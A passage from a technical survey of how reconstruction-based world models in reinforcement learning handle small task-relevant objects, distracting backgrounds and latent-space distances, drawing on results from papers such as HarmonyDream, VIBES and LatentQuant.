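The percentages may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Distinguishing 200 kinds of object requires fine detail, whereas a walking task may depend mainly on the pose of a robot that fills much of the frame. Many control benchmarks show one robot against a plain background, so they more closely resemble the background-free images, where alignment was high. An agent's images also change as its policy improves, while the classification datasets were fixed.

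### Why masking helps and Gaussian noise does not

A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a clean image from a damaged one. Balestriero and LeCun show that the kind of damage determines whether this training changes what the encoder keeps.

Gaussian noise adds the same variance $s$ to every component. For a component with variance $\mu$, the noisy input can then explain at most

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu + s}$$

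of the clean variance. This lowers the worth of every component, but a component with a larger $\mu$ still comes out ahead of one with a smaller $\mu$, whatever the value of $s$. The top $K$ stay the same. In the linear model, Gaussian noise therefore has no effect on how well the latent serves any later task.

Masking blanks out parts of the image, and the decoder must fill them in from what remains visible. Encoding a pattern that spans many pixels remains mostly as useful for reducing the loss, because the visible part reveals the rest, while encoding variation confined to a few pixels becomes less useful because nothing else in the image predicts it. Masking can therefore change the ranking of components, often in favour of whole objects. Balestriero and LeCun point out that masking raised the accuracy of one well-known autoencoder on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from about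 50% to 74%. The best patch size varied with the dataset, and on images of handwritten digits, where alignment was already high, blanking out anything larger than single pixels made alignment worse.

This reasoning suggests that masking single frames would not make the encoder keep the ball's position. Suppose the mask hides each patch with probability 0.75, and one patch can cover the whole ball. The ball is then visible only a quarter of the time, so storing its position reduces the error by about 1 unit instead of 4. Any few visible patches reveal the flicker, so storing it still reduces the error by nearly 17.6 units.

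### Shrinking the target in a control task

Testing pixel weighting in reinforcement learning requires changing how many pixels an important object covers without changing the task. Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*. They used Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target placed randomly in each episode. They trained a Dreamer agent for 250,000 updates on a fixed set of a million recorded steps. Its observations combined a camera image with a list of numbers, including the arm's joint readings.

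Dreamer did far better when the simulator drew the target in the image than when the agent received its position only as exact coordinates. The coordinates add at most three terms to a loss that otherwise sums over every pixel, so a latent that omits them has almost the same loss as one that includes them. FOCUS, an agent with a separate latent for each object, showed the same gap. For both agents, success was higher where the world model reconstructed the target's position more accurately.

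Ferraro and colleagues then varied the size of the drawn target. When its diameter was below about 5 pixels (an area of roughly 20 pixels), Dreamer's world model reproduced its position poorly, and the policy had difficulty bringing the arm to it. With a single-pixel target, the agent did as badly as with coordinates alone. The encoder may have trouble detecting such small targets, but that can't explain the failure with coordinates.

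Ferraro and colleagues also raised the weight of the target in the decoder's loss. At very high weights, the model reconstructed the target well and the agent learned the task, in Reacher and in a task where a robot arm has to move a cube. Since neither the task nor the method of policy learning had changed, this is strong evidence that the original weighting caused the failure. But the best weight may differ from task to task, and finding it can take many training runs.

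They preferred to bypass the latent and give the target's coordinates directly to the policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised Dreamer's score on Reacher from 0.27 to 0.80, and its average over four tasks from 0.32 to 0.60. The new version also calculated the reward from the coordinates instead of predicting it from the latent, so the gain can't be attributed to the policy's input alone. The gain does show that the latent already described the arm well enough to control it but was missing the target.

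### One reward against thousands of pixels

World models like Dreamer do include the reward in their training, through the reward predictor, which could in principle make the encoder keep whatever matters for the task. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, examined why this often isn't enough. The loss of the world model is a weighted sum of an image loss, a reward loss and a dynamics loss:

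$$L = w_o L_o + w_r L_r + w_d L_d$$

By default, all three weights are about 1, but $L_o$ sums the errors over every pixel and colour channel, while $L_r$ is the error in a single number. In DreamerV2, the reward loss was about 100 times smaller than the image loss.

Ma and colleagues set $w_r$ to 1, 10 and 100 in three tasks for a simulated robot arm: pulling a lever, pulling a handle and hammering. Changing this weight alone made the agents learn considerably faster. To see why, they trained world models with different reward weights on the same recordings of the lever task. The default model had learned a false connection between the movements of the arm and those of the lever, so it predicted wrong movements and wrong rewards. With $w_r = 100$, the model's predictions depended on whether the arm had actually lifted the lever. The true state of the environment was also easier to predict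 from the latents of models with a higher reward weight, so the change had improved the latents as well as the reward predictor.

Removing the image loss gave poor and erratic results. Reward alone was too weak a signal to learn from, even with a higher weight. These experiments therefore support reducing reconstruction's share of the loss but not removing it.

Their method, HarmonyDream, sets the weights automatically. In its basic form, each loss $L_i$ gets a trainable scale $\sigma_i$:

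$$L = \sum_i \left(\frac{L_i}{\sigma_i} + \log \sigma_i\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i$ to zero gives $\sigma_i = L_i$, so each loss contributes about 1, however many numbers it sums over. A very small loss would then get a very large weight, which can make training unstable, so the final version uses $\log(1+\sigma_i)$ instead. For a reward loss of 0.01, this lowers the weight from 100 to about 9.5.

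On robot tasks, HarmonyDream raised success rates or returns by 10 to 69 percentage points over the Dreamer agents it modified. In two of the hardest tasks, it succeeded more than 75% of the time at pushing an object and more than 90% of the time at assembling parts, while plain DreamerV2 failed to learn a useful policy. The gains were largest where small objects matter or irrelevant detail varies a lot. They were marginal on standard benchmarks with clean images and large objects, as one would expect if the problem is competition for capacity.

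### What researchers have found since 2025

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out when irrelevant features do harm. They compare reconstruction with joint embedding, which alters each image in two ways and trains the encoder to give both versions similar latents. Both methods can learn to ignore irrelevant variation if the alterations contain enough of it. In the simplest case, the alterations just add more of the same irrelevant noise, scaled by a factor $\alpha$. Let $\nu$ be the largest variance of any irrelevant feature and $\kappa$ the smallest variance of any relevant one. With unlimited data, a linear autoencoder keeps exactly the relevant features if

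$$\alpha^2 > \frac{\nu}{\kappa} - 1$$

If every irrelevant feature has less variance than the weakest relevant one, the right-hand side is negative and reconstruction works without alterations. If the strongest irrelevant feature has four times the variance of the weakest relevant one, $\alpha^2$ must exceed 3. For joint embedding, any $\alpha$ above zero is enough in this case, but the designer must know what kind of variation to add.

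The paper tests this on photographs rather than control tasks. As image corruption went from mild to severe, a masked autoencoder's accuracy fell by 25.1% on average, compared with 10.5% for DINO, a joint-embedding method.

In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) extended the small-object test to five control tasks. They shrank the target in Reacher to a third of its size, the ball the agent must catch in a cup to a twelfth, and the width of the pole it must balance to a twentieth. Their agent replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with one that compares the latent with the encoder's own output, so the number of pixels an object covers no longer directly sets its weight in the loss. It clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks but only matched it on the standard versions. Dropping the decoder was not enough, since decoder-free agents that train on randomly shifted images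 also did much worse than the new agent. Adding such shifts to the new agent hurt it too, perhaps because they distort small details.

Small objects do not always vanish from the latent. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) used probes to test what DreamerV3 keeps of a shape that jumps to a random position at every step in front of video backgrounds. The latent encoded the shape's position precisely, even though that position is useless for predicting what comes next. In a version with two objects of different sizes, it encoded both positions precisely. A small object disappears only if it explains little variance compared with everything else the latent could encode.

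Other results from Zhang and colleagues fit the pixel account closely. When they covered the object with a pattern, a probe identified the pattern from DreamerV3's latent 99.9% of the time but the object's outline only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Changing the outline alters only the pixels near the object's edge, whereas changing the pattern alters the whole object. They then used patterns cut from the background videos and made the objects half transparent, which halves the contrast and so cuts the pixel variance to about a quarter. Accuracy on the pattern fell from 99.7% to 52%. The pattern was still visible, since their own model, which uses attention to limit what the latent must reconstruct, reached 96%.

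Evidence from large video models is more tentative. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark for physical understanding, includes an example in which the compression stage of Nvidia's Cosmos model loses a ball after a few frames, although the ball is still visible in the input. The paper suggests, speculatively, that this happens because the ball is small. The test video was also unlike the model's training data and ran at a much lower frame rate.

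Better reconstruction also does not reliably lead to a better policy. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) compares DreamerV3 with a model that represents a scene as a set of particles. The particle model generally reconstructed images better and predicted about equally well, but its agent underperformed. The agent learned to reach an object but struggled to grasp and lift it. The suggested cause is that when objects touch, the particles may no longer keep them apart, a problem unrelated to pixel counts.

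Several recent designs keep the decoder but change what it is trained to reconstruct. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) reconstructs only the regions selected by an attention mechanism, while *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action.

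## Scenes with irrelevant movement and detail

A moving background changes far more pixels than a ball or a robot's leg does, so if pixel variance determines what a latent encodes, the background should displace task-relevant information. Researchers can test this by adding something irrelevant to the image without changing the task, then measuring how far the agent's returns fall.

### Four kinds of visible feature

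The contents of an image fall into four groups, depending on whether the agent can influence them and whether they affect the reward. The ball game would contain all four if the paddle cast a shadow on the backdrop and a film of moving leaves played behind the ball.

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can influence it | The paddle | The paddle's shadow |
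| The agent cannot influence it | The ball | The leaves |

The shadow and the leaves are distractors. The ball isn't one, although no action changes its path.

This way of sorting comes from Denoised MDP, a method that Tongzhou Wang and colleagues published in 2022. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), the method treats only the top-left kind as useful and tends to overlook things that affect the reward but that the agent can't control. Leaving those out does no harm if they add to the reward regardless of what the agent does, like a bonus that arrives at random times. But the ball's path determines which move is right, so a latent that held only the paddle would be useless for choosing moves.

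### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments start from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that move against plain backgrounds. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, call the original suite a poor proxy for real robots that learn from camera images. Their extension plays natural videos behind the robot, changes the robot's colour and moves the camera. Other researchers change only the background, often using driving clips from Kinetics, a large video collection. Like the leaves, these clips don't affect the reward, and the agent can't influence them.

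### One agent, with and without a decoder

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues used the driving clips in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* to find out which parts of a training objective matter. Their baseline is soft actor-critic with two added predictions. From the latent $z$ and the action $a$, a network $\hat{P}$ predicts the next latent $z'$, and a network $\hat{R}$ predicts the reward $r$ from that prediction:

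$$L = \big\|z' - \hat{P}(z,a)\big\|^2 + \big(r - \hat{R}(\hat{P}(z,a))\big)^2$$

The encoder learns from this loss and from the value function's loss. There is no decoder, and the agent doesn't train on altered copies of its images. On six control tasks, the agent scored nearly as well with distractors as without them.

The encoder collapsed without the reward prediction. The value function's loss also contains information about the reward, but distractors make that signal very noisy early in training, when the value estimates are still poor. Removing the prediction of the next latent reduced performance only slightly.

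Tomar and colleagues then added a decoder that had to reconstruct the full image. This lowered the baseline's returns in scenes with distractors, and since the rest of the agent stayed the same, the reconstruction loss must be responsible. Dreamer failed on some of these tasks and did worse than the baseline on most of them. In clean scenes Dreamer did well, and Tomar and colleagues use its returns there as the upper limit for all the other agents. Its success shows that reconstruction is compatible with good control in clean scenes, but Dreamer differs from the baseline in many ways, so the decoder may not be the cause.

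When rewards are rare, reward prediction no longer prevents collapse. In one task, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup and earns nothing until it succeeds. Until then, a network can predict the zero rewards from any latent, so the encoder needs another training signal. Reconstructing the full image would provide one but would also encode the video in the latent. Tomar and colleagues instead had the decoder reconstruct the moving parts on a black background, and this was enough for the agent to learn the task despite the distractors. They used the simulator to identify which pixels to reconstruct and left open how an agent could identify them itself.

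### Distractors that follow a rule

Suppose each new background is chosen at random from 2,500 images. Encoding which image appeared lowers a world model's reconstruction loss, but at every step it adds $\ln 2{,}500$, or about 7.8, to the term that penalises unpredictable latents. If the background follows a rule instead, this penalty disappears once the model has learned the rule. Encoding a predictable distractor therefore lowers the reconstruction loss without a lasting penalty, but the rule and the images use network capacity.

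Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built such a test. The background is one of 2,500 grids of randomly coloured squares, and the time step and the agent's previous action determine which grid appears. The agent influences the background, but the background has no effect on reward, as with the paddle's shadow. Their scores for a simulated cheetah that has to run are averages over three training runs:

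| Agent | Plain background | Video | Predictable grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 |
| DrQ-v2 | 736 | 364 | 565 |

DreamerV3 reproduced the grids very well, but its images of the cheetah were blurred, and in places the background replaced the animal. The decoder can't be the whole explanation, because DreamerPro, a decoder-free relative of Dreamer, did even worse. Denoised MDP also failed, although it has a category for features like the grids. DrQ-v2 has no world model and trains its encoder as part of learning to act, so its training does not reward predicting the grids. The weakness therefore seems to come from learning whatever is predictable, with or without a decoder.

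### Repairs that keep the decoder

A decoder does little harm if it reconstructs only the parts of a scene that matter for the task, so several methods try to limit reconstruction to those parts. They differ mainly in what information they use to identify them.

*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the reward to separate relevant from irrelevant detail. It trains two world models that together reconstruct the image. The first also learns to predict the reward. The second trains against its own reward predictor, so that its latent contains as little information about the reward as possible. In the ball game, the leaves should end up in the second model, and the policy uses only the first. This works if the distractors contain no information about the reward and evolve independently of the task.

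In tests by Hutson and colleagues, this method scored 549 on the cheetah task with video, more than twice DreamerV3's score, but with a standard deviation of 239 across runs. With the predictable grids, which depend on the agent's actions, it averaged 200. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues compare the method with their own and report that it needs exhaustive tuning and that one of its two models may still end up representing everything.

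Kim and colleagues rely on a person to identify which objects matter. Their agent, Segmentation Dreamer, receives the full image but reconstructs only the pixels that belong to those objects. With exact object masks from the simulator, it generally did about as well with video backgrounds as DreamerV3 did in clean scenes, whereas DreamerV3 failed on all six tasks with video. It did worse on the cheetah task, where the mask covered the cheetah but not the ground it pushes against. Adding the ground to the mask brought the agent close to DreamerV3's result in clean scenes, which shows that a person can misjudge which objects matter even in a simple simulation.

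Exact masks are rarely available outside a simulator, so Kim and colleagues also used pretrained segmentation models, which outline objects in an image, and adapted them with one to ten labelled examples. These models sometimes miss part of the robot, so the encoder learns to leave it out. To reduce this effect, the agent also learns to predict the masks, and it skips the reconstruction loss on pixels that it predicts are relevant but the segmentation model leaves out. This raised the score on the cheetah task from 486 to 619. The agent also scored 521 on a pole-balancing task with rare rewards and video backgrounds, which none of the earlier methods in the comparison solved. The approach is hard to apply when nobody can list the relevant objects in advance, as with obstacles on a road.

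Policy-Shaped Prediction, the method that Hutson and colleagues propose, gets its information from the policy. It measures how much the chosen action would change if each pixel changed slightly, and averages this sensitivity over each object that a segmentation model finds. After rescaling so that the average weight $w_i$ is 1, the reconstruction loss becomes

$$L = \sum_i \big(0.9\,w_i + 0.1\big)\left(o_i - \hat{o}_i\right)^2$$

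Early in training, the policy is poor and its sensitivities are close to random, so they are little help in identifying which pixels matter. The constant 0.1 keeps some weight on every pixel, so the model can still learn about parts of the scene the policy does not yet use.

The full method scored 383 on the cheetah task with predictable grids, compared with 158 for DreamerV3. Much of that gain came from another component, which discourages the encoder from storing the agent's previous action. This component alone scored 324, without any pixel weighting. It suits this test unusually well because the previous action partly determines the grid. On a harder task, making a one-legged robot stand, one of the full method's three runs with the grids succeeded, while all twelve runs of the other world-model agents failed.

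TaskSense, by Islam and Huber, filters the image before the encoder receives it. A small network uses the previous latent to predict how much attention to give each cell of an 8 by 8 grid, and the agent dims the cells with low attention. A penalty on total attention keeps the selection small. To stop the network from dimming everything, the agent must also predict its own last action from the change between successive encoded images. This prediction task treats whatever reveals the action as relevant. In the ball game, the paddle and its shadow reveal the action but the ball doesn't, so the task would wrongly favour them over the ball. Islam and Huber acknowledge that cues to the action may differ from what matters for long-term reward.

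On six tasks with natural backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. On the same tasks with plain backgrounds, DreamerV3 did better, averaging 777 to TaskSense's 708. Most of that gap came from a task in which a two-legged robot has to run, where TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724. Filtering can evidently remove useful information when the background contains no distractions.

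Dreamer 4, a newer and larger world model, has a form of the same problem because its first stage learns to compress video frames by reconstruction, with no information about actions or rewards. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) leaves that stage frozen and re-encodes its latent into four groups, one for each cell of the table of visible features. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and only the two reward-relevant groups predict the reward. This raised the normalised score by 14% on clean tasks and kept background changes out of the reward-relevant groups. However, re-encoding can't restore information that the frozen stage has lost.

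### Replacing the reconstruction loss

Two papers from autumn 2026 replace the reconstruction loss and leave most of the agent unchanged. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) starts from Dreamer and removes the decoder. The model is instead trained to use the latent and the actions that follow it to identify patches of the correct future image among patches from other images. Li trained each agent three times on three control tasks and compared learning curves.

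With plain backgrounds, the new agent and Dreamer performed about equally. When coloured balls bounced around behind the robot, the new agent matched or beat Dreamer on two of the three tasks, with the clearest gain on the cheetah task. With full-colour natural video, it did much better than Dreamer on all three, and Dreamer made little progress. A second decoder-free agent, which predicted the future image's latent without comparing it with other images, failed on all three tasks once the bouncing balls were added, so what replaces the decoder matters as much as removing it.

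Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, isolate the effect of the objective more carefully. Their agent, VIBES, learns a latent that predicts the reward and the next latent as accurately as the full history would. For comparison, they kept the architecture and replaced this objective with a Dreamer-style one that reconstructs pixels. They used all three distractors of the Distracting Control Suite at the easy setting and tested the agents on videos they had not seen before. The table gives average returns over five runs after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals.

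| Task | VIBES objective | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-cup catch | 844 ± 95 | 144 ± 96 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 696 ± 50 | 543 ± 72 |
| Cheetah-run | 489 ± 22 | 469 ± 11 |
| Finger-spin | 670 ± 167 | 347 ± 164 |
| Reacher-easy | 930 ± 12 | 360 ± 280 |
| Walker-walk | 574 ± 56 | 639 ± 101 |
| Mean | 701 ± 29 | 417 ± 49 |

Reconstruction performed clearly worse on four tasks. On Cheetah-run and Walker-walk, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and reconstruction had the higher average on Walker-walk. Freed and colleagues do not establish why the results varied by task, but object size may be part of the reason. In Cheetah-run and Walker-walk, the reward depends on how the robot's own body moves, and the body is fairly large in the image. Catching a ball and reaching a target both depend on a small separate object.

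Like the ball in the ball game, the target in Reacher determines the reward, but no action moves it. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods fail on this task because their latents mostly describe what the agent controls. Sun and colleagues' agent, which combines masking with an objective related to that of VIBES, scored 598, the best result among the other methods.

The loss explains only part of DreamerV3's low score on this benchmark. DreamerV3 averaged 277. The reconstruction version of VIBES scored 140 points higher, and changing its objective added another 284. An earlier decoder-free method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, averaged 68, so leaving out the decoder does not guarantee a good score. A simplified VIBES that predicts only rewards and next latents, much like Tomar and colleagues' baseline, averaged 606.

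Freed and colleagues add a fixed amount of noise to the VIBES latent to limit how much it can hold. They rely on this limit, rather than a penalty in the objective, to keep distractors out. The reconstruction version has the same limit, so its lower returns would be expected if background detail and task information compete for space in the latent.

### Video backgrounds and real scenes

A video pasted behind a robot is close to the worst case for a reconstruction loss, because it fills most of the image, moves constantly and is unrelated to the task. Tests with such videos show that the failure can happen and can be severe, but not how often it happens in ordinary scenes.

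Pasted videos are also unrealistically easy to separate from the task. They never pass in front of the robot, and they change independently of it, as the method with two world models requires. Real distractors can block the view or react to the agent. The decoder-free method in *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates what the agent controls from everything else. According to the paper, such a split works for background detail but not for something that hides the task. Hutson and colleagues' grids react to the agent, as a shadow would, but their random coloured squares do not resemble anything in a real room.

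The position of the robot matters too. In the standard tasks the robot is always in the centre of the image, so training on random crops rarely cuts it out but often cuts out part of the background. Tomar and colleagues found that the normalised score of an agent trained this way fell from 0.34 to 0.23 when they zoomed the camera out, though the runs varied a lot.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each group sets up the backgrounds differently. After 500,000 training steps, DreamerV3 scored 547 on Walker-walk in Freed and colleagues' tests and 738 in Islam and Huber's. Islam and Huber changed only the background and picked a random new frame at every step. They consider this harder than a continuous video, but it may be easier for a world model because there is no background movement to predict.

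Freed and colleagues also tested a more realistic setting, in which a simulated robot arm lifted a cube or turned a tap in front of scans of real rooms. Each episode used one of 88 rooms, and the room did not change during the episode. Reconstruction worked well here. A DreamerV3 model with 10.5 million parameters scored 607 on the cube and 851 on the tap, compared with 562 and 757 for VIBES, and neither difference was statistically significant. DreamerV3 took about twice as many environment steps, although both agents made about the same number of training updates.

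For each image, Freed and colleagues found the five most similar latents from other episodes. On the cube task, 41% of DreamerV3's matches came from the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected if the room had no influence. DreamerV3 thus stored a lot of information about the room and still learned both tasks. Its size seems to have made this possible, since a DreamerV3 model with 0.7 million parameters, compared with 3.3 million for VIBES, scored only 435 on the cube and 105 on the tap.

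## When the information is present but hard for a policy to use

DreamerV3 learned its tasks in front of the scanned rooms even though it stored a lot of background detail. Storing everything does not always work this well, because the policy has to turn the latent into actions. How hard that is depends on how the latent arranges its information, and reconstruction error barely measures that arrangement.

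### One position, two codes

Take any encoder $\phi$ with its decoder $D$, and let $T$ be any invertible function. Then define a new pair:

$$\phi'(o) = T(\phi(o)) \qquad\quad D'(z) = D(T^{-1}(z))$$

Suppose an encoder's latent is scrambled in a reversible way, and a new decoder undoes the scrambling before it draws the image. The original and new encoder-decoder pairs then reconstruct every observation identically. *LatentQuant* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why a policy that worked with the old latent may fail with the new one. A policy trained from scratch can also find one latent much harder to learn from than the other.

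Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time on a 10 by 10 grid, with columns $x$ and rows $y$ numbered from 0 to 9. Each step gives a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches the corner $(0,0)$, and rewards are not discounted. The best return from any cell is then $V^*(x,y) = -(x+y)$.

One encoder outputs the coordinates themselves. Another multiplies each coordinate by 3 and keeps only the last digit, so column 4 becomes 2. Multiplying by 7 and keeping the last digit reverses this, so a decoder can draw the agent in the right place from either latent, with zero reconstruction error. For row 0, the value function looks like this:

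| Latent number for the column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best return, plain coordinates | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −7 | −8 | −9 |
| Best return, scrambled coordinates | 0 | −7 | −4 | −1 | −8 | −5 | −2 | −9 | −6 | −3 |

With plain coordinates, a linear function with three coefficients fits the values of all 100 cells exactly, and the values of any three cells that don't lie on a line determine it. With scrambled coordinates, the best linear function explains only about 7% of the variance in the values. A larger network can fit the values, but it needs more data because one cell's value poorly predicts the values of cells with similar latents. A lookup table with a separate entry for each cell would learn equally fast from either set of coordinates, since it never generalises between cells.

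The zigzag would also be harder for a real decoder to learn, because the decoder is a network too. Training therefore probably favours smoother codes, and the noise in a variational encoder strengthens that preference. But the decoder gets thousands of target values per image, so it can learn to use an arrangement that a policy trained on rare rewards cannot.

### A retrained encoder and an old policy

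Deng and colleagues worked with robot controllers whose policy takes its input from a large pretrained video autoencoder, either Wan2.1 or Wan2.2. To make the autoencoder faster, they ran most of it with 4-bit numbers, which introduces rounding errors. They tried four ways of doing this:

- Direct rounding changes the number format without any further training.
- Joint retraining then trains the encoder and decoder together to reconstruct video despite the rounding.
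- Joint retraining with a penalty also discourages changes in the mean and spread of each latent channel.
- LatentQuant, their own method, first trains the 4-bit encoder to reproduce the original latent for every clip. It then freezes the encoder and retrains only the decoder.

The reconstructed robot videos were scored by averaging seven standard measures of video quality. The change in the latents was measured as their distance from the originals, relative to each channel's normal spread. Task success was measured over 800 simulated trials for Wan2.1 and 500 trials on a different benchmark for Wan2.2.

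| Autoencoder | Version | Video quality | Latent shift | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | Original | 0.7409 | 0 | 95.50% |
| Wan2.1 | Direct rounding | 0.7266 | 0.288 | 94.38% |
| Wan2.1 | Joint retraining | 0.7403 | 4.796 | 10.50% |
| Wan2.1 | Joint retraining with penalty | 0.7341 | 1.190 | 86.75% |
| Wan2.1 | LatentQuant | 0.7340 | 0.202 | 95.75% |
| Wan2.2 | Original | 0.7436 | 0 | 69.80% |
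| Wan2.2 | Direct rounding | 0.7325 | 0.092 | 68.00% |
| Wan2.2 | Joint retraining | 0.7402 | 4.638 | 0% |
| Wan2.2 | Joint retraining with penalty | 0.7407 | 0.995 | 8.40% |
| Wan2.2 | LatentQuant | 0.7414 | 0.062 | 68.80% |

Among the 4-bit versions of Wan2.1, the one made by joint retraining had the best video quality, but its control was ruined. Direct rounding kept almost all of the original success rate despite having the worst video quality.

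In a controlled test, rounding inside the decoder changed the direction of the gradient at the latent by 67 degrees. Over many updates, such gradients moved the encoder away from its original code, while the decoder adapted to the new one.

The policy had learned from the original latents and stayed frozen throughout, so the fall from 95.5% to 10.5% shows that the new latents were incompatible with it. It doesn't show that the new latents had lost information, or that a new policy trained on them would do badly.

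### Distance in latent space

Some agents are given their goal as an image. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) describes an agent that encodes the current observation and the goal image with a variational autoencoder, and whose reward is the negative Euclidean distance between the two latents. Other agents use a world model to simulate action sequences and choose the one whose predicted final latent is closest to the goal's. Both designs compare latents with a fixed formula, which can't be trained to compensate for a poorly arranged latent space.

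Large objects can dominate the distance to a goal image. Suppose a robot arm covers 400 pixels and a puck covers 20, both with the same contrast. If both are in the wrong place, the arm accounts for about 800 differing pixels and the puck for 40. Moving only the arm into place removes 95% of the squared pixel distance. A linear autoencoder that keeps the principal components at their original scale preserves pixel distances, except for the contribution of the components it discards. A deep encoder may rescale these distances, but the reconstruction loss does not favor giving the puck more weight.

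Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, describe this failure in an agent that learns from a world model with an image decoder. When the reward measured the similarity between the current and goal latents, policies in scenes with an arm and loose objects matched the arm's position to the goal and ignored the objects. The same reward worked well when the robot was alone in the scene. As an alternative, they trained a network to predict how many time steps separate two images. An arm can cross the scene in a few steps, so a difference in its position adds little to the predicted distance.

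*ROLL* (2020) tests the effect of the arm more directly. It compares a variational autoencoder trained on whole scenes with one trained on images that show only the object. On all five tasks, latent distances from the object-only model matched the object's true distance from its goal much more accurately.

Accurate prediction doesn't determine latent distances either. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove that two world models can both predict perfectly but differ in which of two goals is closer to the agent. Suppose one goal is 1 column to the right of the agent and another is 2 rows up. Multiplying the column coordinate by 10 changes the distances from 1 and 2 to 10 and 2. The dynamics predictor can adjust to the new scale without any error, and so could a decoder. The theorem applies to any two goals that do not lie along the same line from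 the agent in latent space.

Latent distance is safe under a condition that *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states. If $d(o,o')$ is the distance that matters for the task, there must be positive constants $a$ and $b$ with

$$a\,d(o,o') \;\le\; \|\phi(o)-\phi(o')\| \;\le\; b\,d(o,o')$$

If a planner picks the outcome with the smallest latent distance, the true distance of that outcome is then at most $b/a$ times the best available. If two states that are far apart have similar latents, $a$ must be tiny, which makes this bound too loose to be of much use.

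*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in LeWorldModel, a decoder-free world model. In the paper's simplest test, a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway, and the image depends only on the dot's position. For one goal, latent distance ranked positions almost correctly within 12 pixels, but over the whole map its rank correlation with the true path length was −0.17. Some distant places were close to the goal in latent space, and the planner got stuck there. It reached 91% of goals 25 steps away and 27% of those 75 steps away.

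The position was still in the latent. You et al. linked each latent to its nearest neighbours and used the length of the shortest path through the resulting network as the distance between latents. With this distance, the same world model reached 95% of goals 75 steps away without retraining. The new distance still did better than the old one when they replaced the model's predictions with the simulator's true outcomes, so its advantage did not come only from making up for prediction errors.

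In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) reached the same diagnosis with a linear probe that recovered the position almost perfectly. Changing only the measure of distance had a large effect on goals 100 steps away:

| Measure of distance | Singh's model | Original LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions read by the probe | 88% | 70% |
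| Learned estimate of the number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The learned estimate performed better on Singh's model because it accounted for the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, it was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them. It did worse on the original model, whose predicted latents were further from those of real images. Each figure comes from 50 trials in one very simple environment.

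For two-room goals 100 steps away, Sommer and Schilling replaced latent distance with a learned value function in three standard planners. The effect depended on the world model. With LeWorldModel, success rates rose from 13–24% to 68–73%. With another world model, two planners gained 11 and 20 percentage points, while the third, which had done best with latent distance, fell from 52% to 49%.

### Redundant features and effective rank

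A latent can also slow learning by storing the same information many times. Suppose 49 of its 50 numbers are copies of the lighting flicker in the ball game and one is the ball's column, all with variance 1. The latent's covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 49 for the flicker and 1 for the ball. Gradient descent on a linear value function therefore corrects errors along the flicker direction 49 times faster than along the ball direction, even though the latent stores the ball's column directly.

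Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, tested a remedy on 26 Atari games. Their encoder learns by latent self-prediction from recorded play, using two randomly altered copies of each image sequence. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between number $i$ of one copy's latent and number $j$ of the other's. They add the loss

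$$L_{\text{decorr}} = \sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The second term penalises numbers that duplicate each other. The first makes each number agree across the two copies.

To measure redundancy, they encoded 1,000 images and counted the singular values above 0.01, which gives the number of directions in which the latents vary noticeably. This count, called the feature rank, can be at most 512 here. They then froze the encoder, trained a policy on its latents for 100,000 steps, and scored the policy on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

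| Change to the training | Feature rank | Atari score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 0.189 |
| Batch normalisation | 305 | 0.068 |
| Decorrelation | 421 | 0.451 |
| Contrastive loss | 443 | 0.331 |
| Decorrelation and contrastive loss | 472 | 0.342 |
| Decorrelation and batch normalisation | 500 | 0.264 |

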